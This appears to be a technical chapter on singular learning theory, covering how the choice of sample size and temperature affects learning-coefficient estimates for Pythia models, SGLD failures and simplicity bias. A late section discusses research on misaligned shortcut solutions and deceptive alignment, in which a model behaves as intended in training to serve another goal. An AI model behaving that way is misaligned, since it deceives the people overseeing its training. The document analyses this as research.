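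The reason for avoiding n/log n is practical. As nβ grows, the sampler needs smaller steps to stay stable, and smaller steps make the noise too weak to spread the draws out. Along a direction of curvature h, an SGLD step of size η acts like a gradient step with learning rate η·nβ/2, so the sampler diverges if η·nβ·h is above 4. With h = 1 and nβ = 494 billion, η has to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹². In a flat direction, 200 steps of that size would move a weight by only about 0.00004. With γ = 100, the draws should spread over a distance of 0.1, which would take more than a billion steps. With nβ = 22, a few dozen steps are enough.

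The estimator assumes that w* is a minimum, so a large nβ would also magnify the error if further training could still reduce the loss. In the DCLM fit from the chapter on the loss curve, limited data added 0.032 nats per token to the example run's loss. If the sampler found weights that removed all of this added loss, the estimate would fall by 0.032·nβ, which is about 1 at nβ = 30 and 16 billion at nβ = 494 billion. Unfinished training therefore has little effect on the estimate when nβ is small, which may help to explain why Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training.

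Their experiments also separate two roles of n in the Bayesian theory. The sampler draws its batches from a fixed pool of text, and the pool's size limits the random error in the loss. In their regression models, the estimates stopped changing once the pool was large enough, and batch size hardly mattered. The resolution depends on nβ, which one can set independently of the pool size. As a rule of thumb, they recommend making β as large as possible, up to 1/log n, and γ as small as possible without letting the sampler escape to a better solution.

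### Estimates for the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for open language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 300 for every model. If n were the number of tokens, the rule nβ = n/log n would give about 11 billion.

They call 1/log n the only principled setting for β, but say that it is too small for stable estimation. This would be odd if n were the number of training tokens, because nβ would then be far larger than 30. They probably mean a much smaller n, such as their batch of 32 sequences, for which nβ is about 9.

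Their estimates were in the hundreds. For the models above 70 million parameters, the estimates rose smoothly during training.

To check the estimates, they compared them with how far each model can be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 nats of the original. Their theory predicts that the bits needed per weight, for a loss tolerance of ε, are about

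(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights. They found a linear relation between the estimated LLC and compressibility over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98.

This is good evidence that the estimates rank checkpoints of the same model sensibly, though it is weaker than the R² suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the study excludes all those after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were only weakly related. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. When they removed attention heads at random, several of the loss curves were too irregular to compare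 with the LLC.

The size of the estimates is harder to defend. At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an LLC of 500 would mean that about 500 bits, or 63 bytes, are enough to describe all 6.9 billion weights, which is far too few for a working language model. The formula leaves out a constant that could dominate at such a coarse tolerance, but if it does, the linear relation doesn't test the value of λ.

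Another doubt is that the estimates may describe a much wider region than the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss. If the loss is an average per token, as the paper defines it, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the draws are on average 3.3 nats per token worse than the trained model, and an estimate of 300 means that they are 10 nats worse. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. With rises that large, most of the draws would be badly damaged language models.

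Urdshals and colleagues are open about these limits. They list three:

- The proofs that SGLD converges to the posterior require conditions, such as shrinking steps and long chains, that don't all hold for neural networks.
- The estimates change with β, although in principle the factor nβ should cancel the change.
- Values in the hundreds are unrealistic for networks with up to billions of parameters.

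They therefore compare checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, on the hypothesis that the bias from β doesn't distort such comparisons.

### The estimate for a bowl-shaped loss

We can see why nβ matters by working out the estimate exactly for a loss that is quadratic around w*. Let h_i be the curvature in direction i, and let r = 1/√γ be the sampling radius, which is how far the draws would spread if the loss were flat. The draws have variance 1/(nβ·h_i + γ) in direction i, and this direction raises their average loss by half of h_i times that variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up all directions gives the formula that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use:

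λ̂ = ½ · Σ s_i/(1 + s_i), with s_i = nβ·h_i·r².

A direction with s far above 1 contributes ½, as it should in a regular model. A direction with s = 1 contributes ¼, and one with s = 0.01 contributes 0.005. The estimate therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature is above 1/(nβ·r²).

Hoogland and colleagues stress that the true LLC does not measure curvature. A loss of a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c·w₃² has an LLC of 1.5 for any positive a, b and c. The estimate is independent of a, b and c only when nβ·r² is large. The Pythia settings make nβ·r² equal to 30/300, or 0.1. If a, b and c are all 1, the three curvatures are 2 and the estimate is 0.25. If a, b and c are all 100, the estimate is 1.43. When s, the curvature times nβ·r², is small in every direction, the estimate is about half the sum of the s values.

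Large networks typically have curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude. Suppose a regular model has one million weights, and its curvatures fall as 1/i² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). All the curvatures are positive, so the true LLC is 500,000.

| nβ × squared radius | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 78 |
| 1 million | 785 |
| 10 billion | 74,000 |
| 100 trillion | 498,000 |

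Over most of this range, the estimate grows as the square root of nβ. Multiplying nβ by 100 lets the estimate include directions with 100 times less curvature, which increases the number of included directions tenfold. If the curvatures fell as 1/i^a instead, the estimate would grow as (nβ)^(1/a). The true LLC could therefore be half a million when the estimate is in the hundreds, and a single measurement would not reveal the gap.

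The estimate is too low because the chosen nβ makes weakly curved directions look flat. The model is regular, so singularities do not cause the gap.

Urdshals and colleagues cite a more general result, which Zhongtian Chen and Murfet proved in 2025, that the temperature sets how finely the sampler resolves the loss landscape. At a low nβ, the sampler in effect draws from a truncated posterior, which leaves out the weaker patterns in the data. For example, a pattern that lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per token changes the log-probability of a weight setting by only 0.03 at nβ = 30, so the pattern barely affects the draws. At nβ = 10,000, the change is 10, and weights that don't fit the pattern almost disappear from the draws. Urdshals and colleagues add that this effect isn't fully understood.

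### Pythia-1B at many settings of nβ

Ji and colleagues measured how the estimate changes with nβ in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They varied the weights of one component at a time, keeping the rest fixed. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the two main kinds of building block in a transformer. They scored the model on strings of nested brackets, at the positions where the next token is a closing bracket.

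They used the divergence between the modified model's predictions and those of the original checkpoint as the loss. This makes each checkpoint an exact minimum, so unfinished training can't distort the estimate. They also measured the sampling radius relative to the typical size of the weights. Finally, they approximated the distribution of curvatures numerically at all 154 released checkpoints, which let them evaluate the formula for λ̂ at any nβ without a sampler.

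The table gives the growth of the estimate at the final checkpoint, calculated from the medians over components that they report.

| nβ × squared radius | Estimate relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 125 |
| 1 million | 500 |
| 10 million | 3,300 |
| 100 million | 28,000 |

As nβ increases from 10,000 to 1 million, the estimate grows as roughly the 0.6 power of nβ, close to the square root in the example with 1/i² curvatures. The estimate doesn't level off, as it would at a true LLC. Its growth speeds up at the end, as many very weakly curved directions start to count. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap in the spectrum, meaning that no empty range of curvatures separates the directions that matter from the flat ones.

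They also checked whether anything beyond curvature contributes to the estimate. This matters because singular learning theory differs from ordinary statistics partly in how it treats directions where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. They defined a region where the modified model's predictions stay almost the same, using limits that include a divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Inside it, the next term in the expansion of the loss contributed about 0.03% of the estimate at nβ·r² = 10,000. So for these components, the estimate is a count of curved directions at a chosen resolution.

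The choice of nβ also affected what the estimate measured about the network. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each component's geometry between checkpoints with changes in the effect of deleting that component. The sum of curvatures, which determines the estimate at a small nβ, had a median correlation of 0.51 with the effect of deletion, but much of that came from a trend shared by the whole model. At nβ·r² = 1 million, the correlation was 0.40 and more specific to the individual component. For the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, however, it was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by relying more heavily on directions that the data already constrained, which increases the sum of curvatures but not the count of constrained directions.

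Their results with SGLD are less encouraging for the usual procedure. They ran it on six components or sets of weights at four checkpoints, with γ = 100 and nβ = 636, which is n/log n with n = 5,475 scored positions. With the smaller of two step sizes, the weights moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 chains ended inside the region where predictions are preserved. Nearly all the estimates were negative, and their median was −172. The gradient steps in effect fine-tuned the model on the batch, so the draws had a lower loss than the checkpoint.

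A stronger pull toward the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights within 0.05 of their typical size, Ji and colleagues needed a γ of about 700,000. The loss then had almost no influence on the draws compared with the localizing term. Ji and colleagues concluded that tuning the sampler isn't enough and that one has to restrict the draws to the region explicitly.

The study covers one model and one synthetic task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by the estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from deleting them, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets. Urdshals and colleagues used a different γ and a different sampler, which adapts its step size to each weight, so the negative estimates don't directly apply to their results. The missing plateau probably does apply, since it comes from the curvatures rather than the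 sampler.

### A measure based on real sample sizes

One can avoid choosing nβ by varying the amount of training data itself. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, train a network on N examples for many values of N and look at how quickly its test loss U falls. They define the learning capacity as

C(N) = −N² · dU/dN.

If the test loss is E + λ/N, where N is the sample size, the capacity is exactly λ. For other loss curves, the capacity is a measure of complexity that depends on N. Estimating it involved training 100 networks at each of about 15 values of N, which is infeasible for a large language model.

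In their experiments, the capacity was nearly constant for small N, then rose sharply, and leveled off for large N. An image classifier with 298,542 weights reached a capacity of about 5,800, or 1.9% of its weights. The leveling off is some evidence that a finite-sample complexity can stabilize at data set sizes that people use. But they usually fitted the results with an S-shaped curve, which levels off by construction, though a more flexible polynomial gave similar estimates.

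Language models may never reach such a plateau. With the DCLM fit, the capacity is 0.29 times the product of n and the excess loss, and this product keeps growing with n, as the chapter on the loss curve showed.

### Whether the theoretical value is ever within reach

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that for most networks of realistic size the theoretical λ has little bearing on what anyone measures. (SLT stands for singular learning theory.) The example is a small network that is favorable to the theory, because it is truly singular. It computes

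f(x) = Σ a_j · tanh(b_j·x),

with 128 hidden units and therefore 256 weights. The inputs come from a normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero.

Vaintrob first took the true λ to be 64. If all 128 outer weights a_j are zero, the output is zero for any inner weights b_j. The data then constrain 128 weights, each of which contributes one half to λ.

To find out how much data is needed to see this value, Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a series of increasingly wiggly curves suited to normally distributed inputs. The loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, only the odd-numbered polynomials appear, and their squared coefficients shrink quickly, roughly as e^(−π√k) for polynomial number k. A coefficient whose square is well below 1/n has almost no effect on the posterior.

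By this rule, about 47 odd polynomials matter at n = 15 trillion. Each can add at most one half to the estimate, so it can't be much above 23. An estimate of 64 needs at least 128 polynomials, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ observations. Vaintrob concludes that the singular structure appears only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe."

Vaintrob also sampled from the posterior at a range of temperatures. The estimate grew in proportion to (log n)², as the count of polynomials suggests. This would make the free energy grow like (log n)³ instead of log n. Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is finicky and that the measurement could be flawed.

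In the comments, Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out that the true λ is far below 64. Vaintrob agreed, and said that Watanabe had sent the same correction by email. There is a cheaper way to produce an output near zero, which is to shrink all the inner weights together. This weakens the higher powers of x in the output much more than the lower ones, so the outer weights need less exact tuning. Working out the volume of such settings gives, for h hidden units and any whole number i up to h,

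λ ≤ (h + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

For h = 128, the lowest value is at i = 11 and is about 5.7.

Vaintrob replied that the fundamental issue remains after the correction, because the free energy still can't follow the theoretical formula below some minimum data size. This is true, but the correction changes the numbers enormously. Reaching an estimate of 5.7 takes at least 12 odd polynomials, which puts the minimum at only about 3.5 million observations. The actual threshold could be higher, but the argument no longer shows that it is astronomical for this network. The minimum grows with the width, roughly as e^(4.4·h^¼). For 10,000 hidden units, it is about 2 × 10¹⁹ observations, over a million times the number of tokens in the example run. I think the argument therefore holds for wide networks of this kind, but not for the network Vaintrob chose to illustrate it.

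Gerraty also disputed how far the example generalizes. In a two-layer linear network, λ can be independent of the width, so the amount of data needed to see it needn't grow with the width either. The same can hold with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Vaintrob accepted the point about linear networks. The original post had already made exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear models and for models with perhaps 20 parameters. The polygon network has 18, which may be why the theory predicted its transitions so well.

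Vaintrob's earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, has an example closer to the Pythia-1B results, a learner that approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a simple answer if the singular values of the target matrix, which measure the strength of its components, are either exactly zero or clearly larger than the resolution. In trained networks, most singular values instead fall off gradually, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.3 to 0.5, so there is no clear gap between large and small values, as with the curvatures in Pythia-1B. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

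Neither post argues against measuring λ̂. Vaintrob considers it a well-founded description of a network at a finite resolution and suggests calling it a heat capacity, a term from physics. A heat capacity depends on the temperature, so anyone who reports one has to give the temperature too.

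## How the choice changes complexity predictions

Suppose two solutions compete in the example run, and the complex one has a learning coefficient 1,000 higher than the simple one. To leading order, the posterior prefers the complex solution once its loss is lower by more than

Δλ · log n / n

per observation. The table works this out for each candidate, in nats per token. The last column supposes that the complex solution differs only in having learned one pattern, which lowers the loss by 1 nat each time it occurs, and gives how often the pattern has to occur.

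| Sample size | Value | Advantage needed per token | The pattern has to occur once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 490 million tokens |
| Sequences, with the loss summed over each sequence | 1.83 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 700 million tokens |
| Sequences, wrongly paired with the average loss per token | 1.83 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 86,000 tokens |
| Memory of the optimizer, in tokens | 32 billion | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 million tokens |
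| Optimizer steps | 940,000 | 0.015 | 68 tokens |
| nβ in the Pythia measurements | 30 | 113 | No frequency is enough |

If n is tokens, the complex solution has to gain 30,300 nats over the whole run, which is very little when spread over 15 trillion tokens. If n is sequences, it has to gain 21,300. The difference of 9,000 is 1,000·log 8,192, a constant that drops out of the log n term when we regroup tokens into sequences, so the first two rows agree to within the accuracy of the two-term formula. The third row counts only one token's gain per sequence for the complex solution, which multiplies the threshold by 8,192.

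The fourth row uses the variance-based count for natural gradient at a learning rate of 0.001. With this count, the complex solution's advantage on only 0.2% of the tokens has to outweigh its complexity.

Using the step count as n gives a high threshold because the average loss on each batch then counts as a single observation. Summing the loss over the batch's 16 million tokens would lower the threshold to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using steps as n therefore assumes that the optimizer doesn't move the weights further when the batch is larger.

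The step count is too small to serve as a measure of evidence. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and a finished model has a loss of about 1.7. If each of the 940,000 training steps counts as one observation, that improvement adds up to 8.6 million nats. The complexity penalty can't be larger than this, or the posterior would prefer uniform guessing. But 8.6 million nats is only about 1.5 megabytes, and large language models can recall far more text than that.

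The last row describes a measurement, not the training run. The factor of 30 multiplies the loss in a sampler that starts from the trained weights, so raising it to 300 would change the estimate but not the model. No solution could have an advantage of 113 nats per token, because uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8 nats.

### When the learning coefficient grows with n

These thresholds assume that the difference in λ is 1,000 for every n. But the estimates of λ for Pythia-1B kept growing with nβ, as they do in a regular model with curvatures of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

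In such a model, the estimate at a given n is the rate at which the complexity penalty grows with log n. If the rate is a constant λ, the penalty is λ log n. If the rate grows as √n, most of the penalty comes from the last few doublings of n, and the total is about twice the current estimate. With these curvatures and nβ times the squared radius equal to 10,000, the estimate is 78 and the exact penalty is 154, whereas λ log n with λ set to 78 would give 720.

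Now suppose that a researcher measures a difference of 1,000 at nβ = 30 and that the difference grows as √n.

| Sample size | Difference in λ at that n | Advantage needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or sequences with summed loss | 707 million | 0.000094 |
| Sequences, wrongly paired | 7.8 million | 0.0085 |
| Memory of 32 billion tokens | 33 million | 0.0020 |
| Optimizer steps | 177,000 | 0.38 |
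| nβ = 30 | 1,000 | 67 |

The candidates are in the same order as before. Counting tokens and counting sequences now give exactly the same result, because the difference in λ depends on the resolution in loss per token, which is the same for both. The complex solution is still preferred once n is large enough, because its gain grows like n and its penalty like √n.

With n as tokens, the threshold is 47,000 times higher than before, and a pattern worth 1 nat has to occur about once in 10,600 tokens. If the difference of 1,000 instead held at n = 15 trillion, the threshold would be only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reporting a difference in λ without its nβ therefore leaves the threshold uncertain by a factor of about 700,000. The extrapolation from 30 to 15 trillion is also extremely long, and Ji and colleagues' estimates didn't follow a single power law over the range they covered.

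A growing penalty is hard to distinguish from a sample size that grows more slowly than the data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences generated from a fixed set of tasks, such as urns with different mixtures of colored balls. The transformers behaved like a mixture of two predictors, one that memorizes the training tasks and one that generalizes to any task of the same kind. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as updating the posterior odds between the two. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss but a fixed penalty for its extra complexity.

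In their model, the effective sample size after N optimizer updates is proportional to N^(1−α), where α is a fitted constant. If α is ½, the memorizing predictor wins once √N times its loss advantage exceeds a fixed penalty. Multiplying both sides by √N gives an equivalent condition in which the sample size is N and the penalty grows as √N.

With three fitted constants, the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three different settings. This is good evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it can't show whether the sample size grows slowly or the complexity grows quickly.

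### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in an image classifier

A larger n should allow more complex solutions, so we can test each candidate by changing a training setting and measuring the LLC. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They changed one setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value:

- The learning rate ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, with 512 images per batch and 30,000 steps.
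- The batch size ranged from 16 to 1,024 images, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 steps.
- Momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to each new one, ranged from 0 to 0.9, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 20,000 steps.

A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and a higher momentum each led to a lower LLC estimate and a higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so the training loss couldn't distinguish them.

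The number of distinct images and the number of steps stayed fixed within each sweep, so neither can explain the differences. The number of images processed could explain the batch-size result, because the runs with the largest batches made 2,048 passes through the data and those with the smallest made 32, but it doesn't change with the learning rate or momentum. Training time predicts the opposite of the learning-rate result, since a higher rate means more training time and should allow more complexity.

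In all three sweeps, the LLC estimate rises, as predicted, with the ratio of batch size B to learning rate η, which sets the optimizer's noise. According to *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020), the main effect of a momentum of m is to multiply the learning rate by 1/(1−m), so a momentum of 0.9 acts like a tenfold higher learning rate. With this adjustment, 2B/η varies 40-fold in the learning-rate sweep, 64-fold in the batch-size sweep and 10-fold in the momentum sweep.

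There are reasons to doubt that 2B/η is the right n. Gradient noise almost vanishes once a network fits its training images perfectly, so the formula for steady noise doesn't apply to the later part of these runs. The learning-rate result can also be explained without a sample size. Gradient descent diverges along directions with curvature above 2/η, so a high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, where LLC estimates tend to be higher. Lau and colleagues add that nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful.

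The three sweeps differ from pretraining most in the number of passes. Lau and colleagues also trained ten small transformers with 3.4 million weights for a single pass through about 5 billion tokens, but only to check that the estimates were consistent between random seeds, which they were. Repeating the sweeps on these transformers would test the candidates much more directly.

### Four changes to a single-pass run

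The candidates disagree about how the following changes would affect the complexity of the final model. Sequences behave like tokens in every row.

| Change | Tokens processed | Distinct tokens | Steps | Memory (2B/η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the batch size, same tokens and learning rate | Same | Same | Lower | Higher |
| A second pass through the data | Higher | Same | Higher | Same |
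| Learning rate decayed to a tenth at the end | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| One source moved to the end of the run | Same | Same | Same | Closer to what the last source alone would give |

These predictions assume that complexity rises with n. But Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC of their small language model fell during some stages of training, which lower-order terms in the free energy could allow. An experiment would therefore have to compare whole training curves, not just final values.

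The first change is the most informative because the candidates predict three different outcomes, but only if the learning rate stays fixed. Developers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which leaves both 2B/η and the training time unchanged.

The best evidence on batch size comes from Vyas and colleagues, who measured loss and predictions but not the LLC. At the same number of steps, larger batches had a lower loss, and they conclude that the only benefit of small batches is less computation per step. They also prove that if the loss is quadratic and the noise has the same strength everywhere, extra noise doesn't change the average path of the weights and only raises the expected loss. If these results carry over to language models, progress depends mainly on the number of steps. A larger batch at a fixed token count means fewer steps, so it would give a less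 developed and probably simpler model. The memory count predicts the opposite. Lau and colleagues also found the opposite, but their runs had equal numbers of steps and reused the data many times.

After a second pass, the number of tokens processed is twice the number of distinct tokens. In Chai and Xiong's language models, a second pass was equivalent to about 0.9 of a pass through fresh data, so the number of distinct tokens is a poor guide to performance in the first few passes. Reusing data helps even more in some models that can be solved mathematically. In a single-index model, the output depends on only one hidden direction among the d dimensions of the input, which the learner has to find. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that training on all the data at every step finds this direction from fewer samples than a single pass does.

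*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) identifies targets for which one pass through any fixed multiple of d samples gives no information about the hidden direction, while reusing a number of samples proportional to d reveals it. Suppose the output is z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction. This output has zero correlation with z, so the first gradients don't point toward the hidden direction on average. When the same example returns, the weights already depend on its label, so the next update depends on a transformed version of the label, which can correlate with z.

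*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) analyzes a version of this in which the learner takes two steps on each batch. The learning rate of the first step controls how strongly the label is transformed, and the number of samples needed changes suddenly as that rate varies. So even in these simple models, the number of samples alone doesn't determine what the optimizer can learn.

Most evidence on the third change, a lower final learning rate, concerns the loss. The loss usually drops when the learning rate decays. Under the memory count, this drop would reflect a move to a more complex solution, but it could also come from less noise around the same solution. Vyas and colleagues switched to larger batches partway through GPT-2's training, which changed B/η as much as an eightfold cut in the learning rate would. The optimizer seems to have stayed on the same path, which suggests that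 the drop comes from less noise.

Noise can also distort a comparison of LLC estimates from before and after the decay. If the decay lowers the loss by 0.05 nats by removing noise that the sampler could also have removed, the earlier estimate is too low by up to 0.05·nβ, which is 1.5 at nβ = 30. A small rise in the estimate therefore needn't mean that the solution changed.

The order of the data affects the loss. Chai and Xiong showed this for repeated blocks in their replay experiment, and it is why developers put their best data last. It is less clear whether order affects complexity, because the LLC depends on the data used to measure it. A fair test would train two models on the same tokens in different orders and estimate both LLCs on the same reference text. If n is the number of tokens, the two estimates should agree.

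### The argument that pretraining favors simple solutions

The value of n also matters in a debate about what goals AI models acquire. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider two hypothetical solutions to the same training data. The aligned solution, which does what the developers intended, is complex because human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions. The misaligned one is a simpler shortcut with a slightly higher loss. The posterior puts more probability on the shortcut until n reaches the critical sample size. They also hypothesize that an optimizer at step t behaves like the posterior at some n that grows with t, so training might pass through the shortcut or stop there.

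*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), by contrast, conjectures that a pretrained model fitting flawed human feedback may correct some of the errors, because the intended behavior is a simpler fit than the behavior with errors. In both arguments, the outcome depends on how strong the preference for simplicity is.

Consider a rule that adds 1,000 to λ and lowers the loss by 1 nat at one token in a million.

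- With n as tokens, the rule gains 15 million nats and costs 30,300, so the complex solution wins by a factor of about 500.
- With a memory of 32 billion tokens, it gains 32,000 nats and costs 24,200, so it barely wins.
- With n as steps, it gains about 1 nat and costs 13,750, so the simple solution wins.

If n is the number of tokens, the complexity penalty is tiny for any pattern that occurs often. A rule that comes up once in a million tokens could add nearly 500,000 to λ and still be worth learning. This weakens the claim that a model pretrained on trillions of tokens will learn only a crude version of a pattern that appears clearly and often in the text.

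If λ grows with n, the conclusion holds only for more frequent patterns. In the example with √n growth, the threshold is 0.000094 nats per token, so the one-in-a-million rule would fall below it even when n is the number of tokens. A rule worth 1 nat on one token in a thousand would still exceed it by a factor of about 10.

The choice of n matters least when two goals lead to the same behavior on all the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training because this serves some other goal. If the losses are exactly equal, more data can't shift the posterior toward the complex solution. The leading term then favors the simple one by 30,300 nats with n as tokens and by 13,750 with n as steps. Either margin is overwhelming, so the question is whether an optimizer also favors the simple solution.

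Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) argues that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer singular solutions. On a digit-recognition task, Lau and colleagues found that entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize the free energy of a neighborhood instead of the loss at a point, reached solutions with lower LLC estimates than ordinary SGD did. If ordinary SGD already minimized the same free energy, there would have been little room for improvement.

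The most direct evidence for the trade-off comes from small transformers. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained models with 2.65 million weights to solve regression problems drawn from a fixed set of M tasks. A model can learn a general method that works on any task, or it can memorize the M tasks, which gives a lower loss on the training distribution. For intermediate M, the models first approached the general method and later switched to memorizing. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution rose with M and passed that of the general method at about the value of M where this switch began to appear, as the trade-off predicts.

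But models trained on 362 or more tasks never left the general method, although in theory the more accurate solution must eventually replace it. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between optimizers and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but their analysis doesn't settle which is right. The number of steps and the amount of data processed also increase together in such a run, so the order in which the two solutions appear doesn't show which quantity plays the role of n.

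In that experiment, the simple solution generalized, and more training replaced it with one that did worse on new tasks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* describes how more data can either improve or worsen generalization. Its learner weighs a fixed penalty for a rule's complexity against a benefit that grows in proportion to the number of examples N. With little data, it picks a simple but unreliable shortcut. With more data, it switches to the robust rule. With still more, it may switch to a complex rule that uses clues specific to the sources in the training set. If pretraining works this way and n is in the trillions, the first switch has almost certainly happened for common patterns, and the second may have too.

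Much of the evidence for a simplicity bias may reflect how often patterns occur rather than how simple they are. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may favor patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns are common in natural data. In the classifier that Tsiolis and colleagues solved, every class takes the same number of weights to represent, yet gradient descent learns the common classes long before the rare ones. Someone who saw only the order of learning might conclude that the common classes are simpler.

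To separate the effect of a pattern's complexity from that of its usefulness, an experiment has to vary complexity while holding usefulness fixed. The image benchmark in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* allows this. The network must judge whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5, and each image also has a color and a small watermark that can hint at the answer. The experimenters set how reliable each clue is, and separately set the watermark clue's complexity by choosing how many distinct patterns the network has to memorize. As the training set size N grew, the networks changed the features they relied on in the order that the paper's compression theory predicted. This supports the trade-off but doesn't show which count replaces N in a single pass over text.
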